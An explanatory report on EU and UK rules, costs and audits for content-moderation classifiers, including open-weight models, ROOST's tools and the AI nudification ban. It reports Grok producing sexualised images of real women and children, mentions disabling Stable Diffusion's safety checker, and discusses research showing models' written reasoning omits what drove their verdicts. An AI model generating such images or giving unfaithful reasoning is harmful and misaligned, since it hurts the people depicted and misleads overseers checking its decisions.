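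### Why the platform still answers for the result

No licence can transfer the platform's DSA duties to the developer. The platform must explain a removal, handle the complaint and publish error rates, because it restricted the post. The AI Act also leaves the DSA's rules on liability for users' content unchanged. AliExpress would have had the same duty to reduce systemic risks if someone else had built its moderation software.

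Data protection law assigns responsibility in much the same way. The platform decides why and how to analyse its members' posts, so it is the controller. A vendor that receives the posts and scores them on the platform's instructions is normally a processor, and the GDPR requires a contract between the vendor and the platform. A developer whose model runs entirely on the platform's machines never receives the posts, so it normally has neither role.

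Unlike a free download, a contract with a vendor can include a guaranteed level of service, technical support, notice before the model changes, help with an audit, and compensation if the product doesn't work as promised. But the compensation is often capped at about a year's fees. Suppose the forum has a turnover of €20 million and pays €10,000 a year for moderation. The largest possible DSA fine would be €1.2 million, and under such a cap the vendor would pay at most €10,000 of it. The forum would still have to correct the breach.

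The forum could have both open weights and a contract by paying a specialist to run Shieldstral. If the specialist went out of business, the forum could move the same model elsewhere. Mistral would still owe the forum nothing under the Apache licence, so any promise about accuracy would have to come from the specialist.

Running the model in-house makes it easier for the forum to test for bias lawfully. To find out whether a classifier treats gay or Muslim users unfairly, the forum may need sensitive data about them, which the GDPR normally restricts. The July amendments allow providers and deployers of any AI system to use such data to detect and correct harmful bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymous data won't do. The organisation must protect the data with strong security, keep it from other parties, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. A forum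 that sent test posts containing such data to a vendor's server would have trouble meeting the requirement to keep it from other parties.

### Classifiers that guard chatbots

Signing the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most powerful models, those with systemic risk. The chapter lists filtering a chatbot's inputs and outputs as one possible way to reduce that risk. It also lists training the model to refuse requests and giving other companies tools to reduce the risks. Those tools could include an open classifier.

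The chapter focuses on severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. A filter that catches insults but misses questions about nerve agents would do little to meet the chapter's requirements.

A developer that signs the code must also decide who inside the company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For a filter on biological weapons, one executive might own the risk, a safety team might monitor how often the filter fails, internal auditors might check their work, and a board committee might oversee them all.

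The DSA approaches chatbots differently. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The new duties concern ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. It has four months to comply, which fits the end-of-December deadline reported in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026).

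OpenAI had already published DSA transparency reports in which it treated ChatGPT as an ordinary search engine. It will now have to report every six months. Only very large platforms, not search engines, have to break down their error figures by language, so readers may never learn whether ChatGPT's filters work worse in Latvian than in English. The designation also doesn't settle whether OpenAI must explain why a filter blocked a prompt, because the duty to send a statement of reasons applies to hosting services.

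The July amendments connect the AI Act to the DSA. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act against providers of AI systems that are, or are part of, very large platforms or search engines. That wording seems to cover the classifiers Reddit builds into its moderation. Assessment of such systems starts with the risk assessment and audit that the DSA already requires. National authorities remain responsible for the football forum's classifier.

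### The ban on nudification tools

An image generator's legality in the EU can depend on a classifier. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

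The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into X. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok edit photos of women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images, which it often posted publicly. X added restrictions after an outcry. On 26 January the Commission opened a DSA investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service.

A provider breaks the new ban if it sells or releases a system whose purpose is to make the prohibited material. Safeguards are no defence in that case, although a tool for making intimate images with consent is lawful if it reliably checks that consent. The provider of a system with another purpose, such as Grok or a general photo editor, breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the prohibited material without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate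 safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse.

The amending regulation's recitals list possible safeguards, including content classification and filtering, cleaning the training data, and training the model to refuse. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider therefore needs test results, including from users who try to get around the filter. A low blocking threshold would be sensible, since blocking a harmless picture does less harm than a missed detection that may result in a fake nude of a real person.

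Filtering is easier for the generator than for a forum, because the generator can block every request to undress someone in an uploaded photo without having to determine whether the person consented.

A separate classifier gives much weaker protection if people can download the generator. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came with a safety checker that users could switch off by changing a line of code. That would be hard to call a "significant technical modification", so developers of open generators should rely more on what they leave out of the training data and what they teach the model itself to refuse. Under the recitals, though, what a provider must do after discovering misuse depends partly on how it released the system, because it can't recall downloaded copies.

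Testing the safeguards for child abuse material raises the same legal problem that hampers the training of detection models in the UK. According to the recitals, the ban should not prevent legitimate testing of whether a system complies, provided national law recognises a defence for it. A developer would need to check the law in each country where it runs such tests.

The ban also covers companies and other deployers that use a system to make this material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting privately, so if a forum member makes a fake nude of a referee at home, that is a matter for criminal law. If the member posts it, the forum has its usual DSA duties.

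Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the day after the ban began that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and the Commission has also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep these apps from spreading. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

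## Do free models put compliance within reach of small platforms?

A platform that uses a free model still has to pay for moderators, a computer and someone to maintain the system, and these cost far more than most small platforms would save on the model. Running a model in-house also lets a platform check posts without sending them to a vendor or risking that the vendor withdraws the tool.

### The case for shared tools

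Large platforms write their own moderation software, but small ones may lack the engineers to do so and must otherwise buy it or go without. ROOST, the non-profit that worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, launched in Paris in February 2025 to offer small platforms free, open-source tools. It had $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025). Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, told Platformer that safety engineers were frustrated at having to build the same tools from scratch at every company.

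In *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, a talk on behalf of ROOST, Blaede and Bertucio add that existing tools are often unaffordable for small platforms or require a long application, and that some small platforms don't know they need them.

A platform that buys a tool from a vendor can also lose it at short notice. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a startup that scanned content for other companies, and cut off Smyte's customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord was one of those customers and had to build a replacement. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, told Platformer that Snap, Reddit and others had already built what Discord needed, but only for themselves.

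### What ROOST supplies

ROOST doesn't write content rules or train detection models. It mainly supplies the software that a platform needs around a model.

Coop is a review console where moderators work through queues of flagged posts. For the post about the man in the scarf, it could show the moderator the rest of the thread and the member's history, which the classifier was not given. Coop also records decisions, matches images against hash databases, and can blur images to protect moderators. ROOST bought the underlying technology from a startup called Cove and released version 1.0 in June 2026.

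Osprey, a rules engine that Discord built and donated, combines facts about an account or event and acts when they match a rule. One of Bluesky's rules, about 20 lines long, labels new accounts from certain countries as spammers if they link to a known T-shirt spam site. A rule can also use a classifier's score, so a forum could hold any post that scores above 0.9 and comes from an account less than a day old.

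The ROOST Model Community helps platforms choose open models and turn their policies into prompts. It started with gpt-oss-safeguard and in October 2026 added PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the company Musubi. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) explain in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* that PolicyLM reads a platform's policy and scores several categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. Shieldstral needs a separate pass for each rule to give the same detail.

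Four services illustrate how platforms use the two main tools.

| Service | Tool | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | Osprey | About 400 million actions a day, checked against 2,288 rules |
| Bluesky | Osprey | Over 45 million events and 100,000 enforcement actions a day |
| Matrix, a network for open messaging apps | Osprey | In use, but ROOST gives no figures |
| Kyodo, a messaging app | Coop | About 5,600 cases in one week, with six reviewers |

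The Discord figures come from Miller and Ayu's *Osprey* and date from December 2025. Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* also reports that Bluesky's safety team now writes 22 rules a month, up from 13, and saves an estimated $70,000 a year on data storage. That is a cut of about 70%, which implies that Bluesky still spends around $30,000 a year on storage even though the software is free.

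Bluesky had about 39 million users in September 2025 and Discord is larger, so their experience proves little about small platforms. The app Kyodo is a better test. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026), Kyodo pays $260 a month to run Coop, about 60% less than the alternatives. In its first two weeks with Coop, it sent 19 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse reports. ROOST says Kyodo would otherwise have missed these cases, but ROOST promotes the tool and had no control group.

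### A budget for 200,000 posts a day

Suppose a forum much busier than our football forum receives 200,000 posts a day, or 2.3 a second on average. It runs Shieldstral on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory and flags 1% of posts. If a person spends 30 seconds on each flagged post, reviewing all 2,000 takes 16.7 hours a day.

Such a card has become much more expensive. The 16-gigabyte version of Nvidia's RTX 5060 Ti cost €530 in Germany and $570 in the US in July 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). By August the US price was above $700. In November, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. A cautious buyer might set aside €1,000.

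The other figures in this budget are assumptions.

| Item | Cost per year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | €333 | €1,000 spread over three years |
| Rest of the computer | €333 | €1,000 spread over three years |
| Electricity | €788 | 300 watts at all hours, €0.30 per kilowatt-hour |
| Engineer | €20,800 | One day a week at €400 |
| Reviewers | €121,667 | 6,083 hours at €20 |
| Total | €143,921 | |

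The computer and its electricity account for 1% of the total cost, and the reviewers for 85%. The forum needs about 117 hours of review a week, which is three full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Thirty seconds per post is also optimistic for one like the post about the man in the scarf, because the moderator has to read the thread. The budget doesn't include handling complaints or the labelling needed to measure recall.

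Kyodo's $260 a month doesn't include wages either. At 30 seconds each, 5,600 cases a week take about 47 hours, which would cost roughly €4,000 a month at the same €20 an hour.

Open weights don't save much on the model itself, because some hosted classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation service, are also free. They can save more by reducing the number of posts that reviewers have to read. The forum could buy a second card and have the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard check the 2,000 flagged posts. If the model wrote 300 tokens of reasoning per post, it would need to produce about seven tokens a second on average, compared with nearly 700 if it checked every post. If it cleared half of the flagged posts, the forum would save about €61,000 a year on reviewers. Some of the cleared posts would be real violations, so reviewers should check a sample of them before the forum relies on the saving.

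### Keeping posts in-house

A forum that runs its own classifier doesn't have to assess whether a model vendor can lawfully transfer members' posts outside Europe, and one fewer company could leak them.

But a platform that hosts its own review console can still send content to outside services. ROOST writes that all the data Kyodo uses for safety stays within Kyodo's systems, yet its diagram of the setup shows Coop checking content with OpenAI's moderation service. Any content checked this way leaves Kyodo's systems. In its May 2026 roadmap, ROOST (2026) was still only exploring whether to let users run an open-weights model directly within Coop. A forum that wanted to use Shieldstral with Coop would probably have to host the model separately and connect the two.

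Kyodo also rents its servers from the cloud company DigitalOcean. A forum that does the same still has an outside company storing its members' data, and needs a contract with that company.

A platform that keeps its own data must also protect it. A moderation system collects the most sensitive posts on a site and notes on who wrote them. Discord limits which staff can see particular events, requires them to justify access, and logs what they do. Kyodo's previous system had no real permissions, but Coop lets Kyodo give an outside moderator fewer rights than an administrator. A careless forum running a local model could easily protect its members' privacy less well than a competent vendor would.

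### When a vendor closes its tool

The planned closure of Perspective API is a good test of how useful a local model is. The service was handling 500 million requests a day in February 2021 (Jigsaw, 2021). As of 5 December 2026, it is still due to close on 31 December. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or higher limits after February 2026. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

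Perspective's closure affects small forums directly. Discourse, which makes widely used forum software, has an official plugin that sends posts to Perspective. The plugin can ask members to reconsider a post before submitting it, and can flag posts for moderators. On the plugin's support page, one forum owner wrote that they had basically no other tool for detecting toxicity. Discourse's staff recommend its newer AI plugin, which uses general language models.

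A general model can follow a forum's own rules, which Perspective could not. But if the model runs on a vendor's servers, the forum still depends on an outside company. The same owner had found Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 no longer good enough for their community, and a reply pointed out that it was already several versions behind.

Changing classifiers also takes work, because a 0.9 from Perspective doesn't mean the same thing as a 0.9 from Shieldstral. A forum should compare the two on the same posts before it chooses a new threshold. After 31 December, it can do this only with Perspective scores it has saved. The Discourse plugin can score old posts and store the results, so a forum that already has access to Perspective could still use December to build a test set.

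A forum running Shieldstral locally would face no such deadline. If Mistral stopped supporting the model, the forum's copy would keep working, and the Apache licence is irrevocable for users who follow its terms. The forum would have time to choose a replacement, though the old model would become less reliable as members' language changed.

### Skills, upkeep and other people's money

Free tools still require technical skill. Bluesky's engineers had to connect Osprey to the network's stream of posts, write custom functions for moderation actions, and build software to carry those actions out. Kyodo switched to Coop within days of deciding to, but struggled at first because the documentation was incomplete. Volunteers helped it interpret error logs and reduce its storage use.

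Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, warns that small developers and non-profits may lack the expertise to adapt open-source tools, and suggests that ROOST offer training, grants or technical support. ROOST acknowledged in its roadmap that Coop was complicated to deploy, and planned to simplify it in version 1.0.

Somebody also has to maintain the tools. Khan cites Log4j as an example of how much can depend on a few developers. A serious security flaw in this widely used open-source software exposed systems around the world. By May 2026, ROOST had many outside contributors but had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team, and some of its planned features depend on continued funding. A forum that installs Coop needs someone to apply security updates and, every few months, to test the classifier on recent posts.

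Much of the funding for open tools comes from the large companies whose power those tools might reduce. If Google and OpenAI stopped paying, platforms could keep using the code and anyone could continue developing it, which is much better than what happened to Smyte's customers. But a small forum is unlikely to develop the code itself.

The dependence is greatest for new child abuse images. ROOST calls detecting them an urgent need but isn't building a detector. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a classifier for them that works with Coop. It is free, but only for organisations that OpenAI approves, as ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains. Applicants must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. There are good reasons to restrict access to such a tool, but doing so makes small platforms rely on a large company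 for one of their most serious safety tasks.

Coop's built-in reporting is also designed for American law. A British forum must report to the National Crime Agency, so it should check whether a report through Coop would satisfy that duty. According to its roadmap, ROOST planned to add support later for a format used by hotlines in other countries.

### Distrust in the fediverse

The fediverse is a network of thousands of independent social servers, such as those using Mastodon, whose members can follow and reply to one another. Volunteers run many of the servers, and many of the people involved prefer to moderate by hand, even though free moderation tools might seem to suit them.

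Evan Prodromou, who helped write the protocol that connects the servers, said at a 2026 conference that vulnerable groups there, including LGBTQ people and political dissidents, have "very little trust in automated systems" because such systems worked against them on other platforms. Early tests in which Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic suggest the distrust is reasonable. An open-weights model lets a server's members write the rule it applies and test it on their own posts, but it may still have the same bias from its training.

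Prodromou nevertheless welcomed ROOST's tools, because communities can build their own priorities into them. A server could start by using a classifier only to decide which reports its moderators read first. Members could then see how often the moderators disagreed with the classifier before letting it hide anything.

Lack of knowledge is another obstacle. In *T&S Across the Fediverse*, Blaede (2026) asked roughly 30 people at the conference whether they were familiar with "trust and safety", the industry's name for this work, and only two raised their hands. Blaede, who works for ROOST, accepts that it may not make sense for every tiny server to run all the tools itself. Developers are working on a standard that would let servers share outside providers, including ones for moderation.

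A shared provider would spare the operator of a 20-member server from buying a graphics card and learning to use it. But the operator would again have to send the server's posts to a third party, and one badly chosen threshold could affect hundreds of communities at once. Servers would be safer if their operators could choose among several providers and overrule any decision.

### Which small services need this?

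The EU's Digital Services Act exempts most small firms from its complaint and reporting duties, so many will never need a classifier to comply. The UK's Online Safety Act has no general exemption for small services, but their duties depend heavily on risk. For a small service, the type of content and who the users are usually matter more than how many there are.

| Service | Duty most likely to require new tools | What would help |
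|---|---|---|
| Hobby forum with 300 posts a day | None in most cases | Moderators and a way to report posts |
| EU marketplace with many personal ads | Finding ads with sensitive data before publication, after *Russmedia* | A classifier and identity checks |
| Small file-sharing site at high risk of hosting child abuse images in the UK | Detecting known images under Ofcom's codes | Hash matching and trained reviewers |
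| Small chat app popular with British children | Protecting children from harmful content and contact | A classifier, limits on contact from strangers, and trained reviewers |
| EU platform with 60 staff | Handling complaints and publishing error rates | A classifier, a review console and good records |

The platform with 60 staff probably has the most to gain. It is too big for the DSA's small-firm exemption but may have only two or three people working on moderation. Coop could give them queues and records they would otherwise have to build. The marketplace and the chat app could also benefit from a local classifier, because they handle especially sensitive data.

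The hobby forum has little reason to install any of this. At ten seconds a post, one volunteer could read the day's 300 posts in 50 minutes, and would be better than Shieldstral at recognising jokes.

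## Can outsiders check moderation better when the weights are public?

If the football forum announces that it moderates with Shieldstral, a member who suspects that the model is unfair to Muslim fans can download it and test it without asking the forum or Mistral for permission. They could write 2,000 harmless sentences about Catholic fans, replace "Catholic" with "Muslim" in a copy, and count how many sentences the model flags in each set. If it flagged 20 in the first set and 60 in the second, that would be strong evidence of bias, and anyone who doubted the result could repeat the test. The member could also compare two languages or two releases of the model, or run the model on one of their own posts that the forum removed.

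Developers don't always publish tests of whether their classifiers flag harmless posts about one group more often than another. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the two models score between 91% and 95% on a benchmark for stereotypes in a chatbot's answers, which doesn't measure this. Because the weights are public, a researcher can run the test without OpenAI's help.

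The results tell members something about the forum only if the forum really uses the model it names.

### Is the published model the one in use?

OpenAI's own products rely on Safety Reasoner, the unreleased internal tool behind gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI compared the two by giving each model several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. So on at least 5.9% of the test items, Safety Reasoner was right and the larger public model was wrong. A bias found in gpt-oss-safeguard would be a reason to suspect the same bias in ChatGPT's filters, but not proof of it.

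If a platform retrains an open model, tests of the original public weights may not show how the platform's version performs, since even light retraining can substantially change the rates of false positives and false negatives. The platform could publish its retrained weights too, but if it trained the model on members' private messages, outsiders might be able to extract fragments of those messages from the weights.

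A hash can prove that two model files are identical, but outsiders can't see the file on the forum's server. The forum could publish the hash of Shieldstral and run something else. Members could test this indirectly by submitting harmless posts and comparing the forum's decisions with the model's scores, but if the two didn't match, the forum might be using a different threshold rather than a different model. Somebody has to inspect the server and its logs to establish which model the forum runs.

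### What it takes to rerun a decision

Even if the forum does use Shieldstral, the weights are only one of the things a checker needs.

| What the checker needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | An updated or retrained copy may give a different score |
| The written policy and any other instructions | A single word such as "strict" can change the result |
| The threshold | A post that scores 0.82 comes down at 0.8 and stays up at 0.9 |
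| The input as the model received it | The software may have cut a long post, shrunk a photo or left out the thread |
| The settings | gpt-oss-safeguard may reach another verdict if it reasons for longer |
| Any rules applied afterwards | The forum may spare long-standing members or let a moderator overrule the model |

Public weights supply the first item, and the forum holds the rest.

Shieldstral should give a post almost the same score every time. Different hardware can change the last few digits, which matters only if the score is very close to the threshold. Gpt-oss-safeguard generates its reasoning word by word, usually with some randomness, so a checker should run it many times. If only 60 of 100 runs flag the post as a violation, its removal depended partly on chance, and the member could use that in a complaint.

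Two platforms can use identical weights and correctly reach opposite results if their policies differ. OpenAI suggests using gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, to find gaming-forum posts about cheating. Suppose a player posts "The wall hack still works after Tuesday's update" on two gaming sites that use the model. The first site's policy bans any post that could help people cheat, so the model finds a violation. Volunteers run the second site to report working cheats to game developers, and their policy allows such posts, so the model finds none. An outsider who had the weights but neither policy couldn't tell whether either site had made a mistake.

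Now suppose the second site adopts the first site's policy word for word. The model finds a violation on both sites, but the second site's software hides a post only if another user also complains. Nobody complains, so the post stays up. An outsider who reran the model could wrongly conclude that the second site had hidden it.

### What the DSA gives people who check closed systems

The DSA gives some outsiders access to information that public weights don't contain. Article 37 requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the DSA's most significant innovations because critics have long seen platforms' own transparency reports as public relations.

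The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules for audits. A platform must give its auditor access to its staff, IT systems, testing environments and all the data the audit requires, including personal data. The auditor must always test the platform's internal controls, but has to test the algorithms only if it has reasonable doubts about compliance or considers such tests necessary. The recitals mention content moderation systems and suggest that auditors independently reproduce accuracy figures. Auditors who use a sample must justify its size and how they chose it.

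An auditor can therefore rerun a closed classifier's decisions with everything in the table above. Public weights would add a check on the platform's testing environment, which might not behave like the live system. Under the audit rules, an error or misrepresentation in that environment counts as a misstatement, just like a false figure in a document. If the platform says it uses an unmodified public model, the auditor can run the same posts through its own copy and compare the results.

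Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. The researchers must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests, and they may have to work with sensitive data in a secure environment. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) noted that request forms were hard to find and that platforms tended to answer slowly and vaguely. The Commission has since adopted more detailed access rules.

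Public weights let researchers design and debug a test before they request internal data, and then ask for only the policies, settings and logs they lack. Journalists and ordinary users, who don't qualify for access to internal data, can test the model too. But the weights contain no record of what the platform removed.

The Commission gains the least from public weights, because it has the strongest powers and can already examine a closed model. Under Article 69, its inspectors can enter a very large platform's premises, copy records and demand explanations of its algorithms. Article 72 lets it order access to databases and algorithms and appoint outside experts to help. Public weights would mainly let those experts study the model in advance and let others repeat their tests afterwards.

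Public weights may matter more on smaller platforms. National regulators can inspect the football forum, but the forum doesn't need an annual audit, and Article 40 gives researchers no right to its internal data. If the forum used an unmodified open model and published its policy, members could at least check whether the model's classifications made sense, though they would still have to trust the forum about which model it ran.

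### What auditors test in practice

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the sections on recommendations, advertising and children in the 2024 audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the service could tell minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure. Meta's auditors accepted users' stated ages.

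In the test closest to content moderation, the auditors checked that the system automatically blocked TikTok ads containing forbidden keywords. This can show that a word filter works, but not whether advertisers can get the same message through by rewording it.

TikTok's auditors admitted that they couldn't establish whether its recommendation settings had worked throughout the year. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors acknowledged such limits, while other platforms received positive conclusions despite similar difficulties. That could discourage auditors from being candid.

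The following year, auditors gave some attention to classifiers' error rates. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. Of the conclusions on the Article 15 duty to publish transparency reports, 22% were negative. Auditors also commented that some transparency reports lacked accuracy and error figures for automated tools, or didn't match the platform's internal data. Outsiders couldn't have found those mismatches even with the weights. However, auditors described their own testing inconsistently, so readers often can't tell how thorough it was. KPMG isn't a neutral judge of the audit system, because it audits platforms itself, including TikTok.

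Auditors can also miss large problems or leave them to the Commission. According to KPMG, X received no negative conclusion on any individual duty in that round. Yet Trujillo and colleagues point out that X has never reported removals for breaches of its own terms to the public database. The overall audit opinion on X was negative, but only because of the number of open Commission investigations.

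Platforms choose their auditors, which may affect the results. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative opinions even in areas the Commission was investigating. X then changed auditor, while the other platforms kept theirs, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). An auditor that wants to keep a client has an obvious reason to be cautious about giving negative opinions, though the change doesn't prove that X was looking for a more lenient firm.

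Platforms also define many of the benchmarks that auditors use, as the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes. If a platform set itself a recall target of 50% and met it, an auditor who thought the target too low could still find the platform compliant and add a comment. If the model's weights and the policy were public, outsiders could measure the model's recall at other thresholds and show whether a higher target was realistic.

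According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), child safety dominates the reports, some of which were still unpublished on 1 December. The auditor FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, a conclusion that doesn't require testing any model.

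According to TikTok's 2026 risk report, the company labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir couldn't tell whether that was all of the AI-generated content on TikTok. If TikTok's detector were public, researchers could measure its recall on a collection of AI-generated videos, but they would still need a sample of TikTok's uploads to estimate how many it misses on the platform.

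The Commission doesn't have to accept a platform's account of its own risks. On 3 December 2026 it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or effectively reduced the risk of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram. The risk had stayed largely the same over Meta's first four annual assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still contest the findings.

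### Comparing public reports with internal data

Regulators still rely heavily on what companies tell them. Scott (2025) reports in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that EU officials expect data access to give them more independent information. Tessa and colleagues propose using this access to check platforms' figures in two stages.

A program could compare the totals in a platform's transparency report with its entries in the public database, as Trujillo and colleagues have done. But the platform supplies both sets of figures, so even a perfect match would show only that they were consistent.

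The second stage would compare the database with the platform's internal data, obtained under Article 40. Researchers would collect everything the platform had moderated in a given period, use AI to classify it by type of violation, and reconstruct the statements of reasons that the platform should have sent. They would then compare these with the real ones. An open classifier would suit this work because researchers could run it inside a secure environment without sending users' posts to a vendor.

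Some of the differences would be the classifier's mistakes, so people would have to check a sample. Using the platform's own model could also hide errors, because the model would probably repeat them. The method can't find violations that everyone missed, because it starts with posts that the platform moderated.

Researchers reconstructing old decisions also need to know the rules in force at the time. Open Terms Archive (2025) tracks changes to online services' terms and now to very large platforms' risk reports, which companies could previously alter without leaving a public record. Platforms usually keep the instructions they give their classifiers private, so outside archives can't track those.

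### Is the written reasoning the real cause of the verdict?

A checker can read the reasoning gpt-oss-safeguard gives for calling a post a threat and judge whether it is sound. But the model may have reached its verdict for some other reason, so reading its reasoning may not replace other checks.

OpenAI didn't directly train the models to make their reasoning look a certain way, because it wanted to study how they reach decisions. It warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the operator supplied. The reasoning for a removal might therefore include a rule the forum never wrote.

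*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) examined cases in which a hint added to a multiple-choice question changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. A model can therefore give a plausible explanation that omits what changed its answer. The percentages may not apply to a safety classifier, because they come from older, general-purpose models answering exam-style questions.

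Anyone with the weights can test whether gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning reflects what determines its verdicts. They could take a few thousand posts that are borderline threats, change only the author's name from a typically German one to a typically Turkish one, and find the posts whose verdict changes more often than it does between repeated runs of the same text. If the reasoning for those posts covers only the wording of the threat, it omits part of the cause. A checker could also replace the model's reasoning with an argument for the opposite conclusion and let the model finish from there. If the verdict usually stayed the same, the written reasoning probably had little influence on it. Hosted services often don't allow that kind of editing.

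If a member complains that the model misjudged them because of their name, rerunning the model with another name gives better evidence than reading what it wrote.

### Public weights and evasion

Public weights also let people who want to break the rules look for a model's blind spots. Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent this, because people can post different versions of a message and see which ones stay up. But it makes the search slower and easier to notice, since every attempt has to pass through the platform.

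A platform can reduce the risk by combining an open model with a private one, or with signals such as the age of an account. But if the private model can remove posts by itself, outsiders can check only part of the system. The forum could use its private model only to flag posts for moderators, and base every automatic removal on the open model and a published rule. A member whose post was removed automatically could then test the open model, if the forum also gave them the settings it had used.

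## Does cheap automated moderation weaken accountability?

Once a platform has a classifier running, checking one more post costs almost nothing, but asking a person to review the result still costs wages. This difference is the basis of a pessimistic argument about accountability:

1. Each decision becomes cheaper, so platforms make more of them.
2. The number of wrong decisions grows with the total.
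3. Human review and appeals grow more slowly, because people have to do the work.
4. Platforms therefore correct a shrinking share of their mistakes.
5. They still send the explanations and publish the reports, so they look accountable.

If the football forum goes from 200 removals a month to 2,000, and 5% are wrong in both cases, wrongful removals rise from 10 to 100. A volunteer who has time to correct 10 a month used to correct all of them and now corrects a tenth.

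On the largest platforms, the number of moderation decisions hasn't simply changed in line with their price, and platforms reverse millions of decisions after users complain. The argument that cheap automated moderation weakens accountability is much stronger for independent review, which reaches very few people.

### Does a lower price bring more decisions?

Large platforms have had cheap automation for years but use it to very different extents. In late 2025, YouTube took about 10,000 moderation actions per million EU users a month and Pinterest about 355,000, according to *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026).

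In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would cut back automated moderation worldwide, and acknowledged that more harmful content would appear as a result. The Danish centre cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that moderation on Instagram in the EU fell by 74% during 2025. Moderation fell after Meta changed its policy, even though each decision cost little.

The rise in TikTok's removal totals isn't evidence for the pessimists, because the totals can't be compared. TikTok removed about 27.8 million items in the EU in the first half of 2025 and about 104 million a year later, but the later figure includes comments and the earlier one doesn't, as Global Dating Insights reported.

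Price probably matters more to small platforms. Volunteer moderators may read only the posts that members report, while a free classifier could check every post. If a forum removed everything the classifier flagged, the number of decisions it makes could multiply within a day. Many forums of this size are also exempt from the DSA's complaint rules, so the argument's first step is most convincing where users have the weakest right to appeal.

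### Fewer moderators

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, slightly more than in late 2023, according to Euronews (2024). Social Media Today reports 3,738 moderators for the first half of 2026, a fall of 41% while TikTok's EU audience was growing. The latest figure is 64 higher than the previous one, so the fall happened earlier.

It also predates this summer's cuts in Dublin, where TikTok has a trust and safety hub. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) put the net loss at about 300 jobs, after counting 320 new posts. TikTok announced further lay-offs there in September, according to the newspaper's *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (2026).

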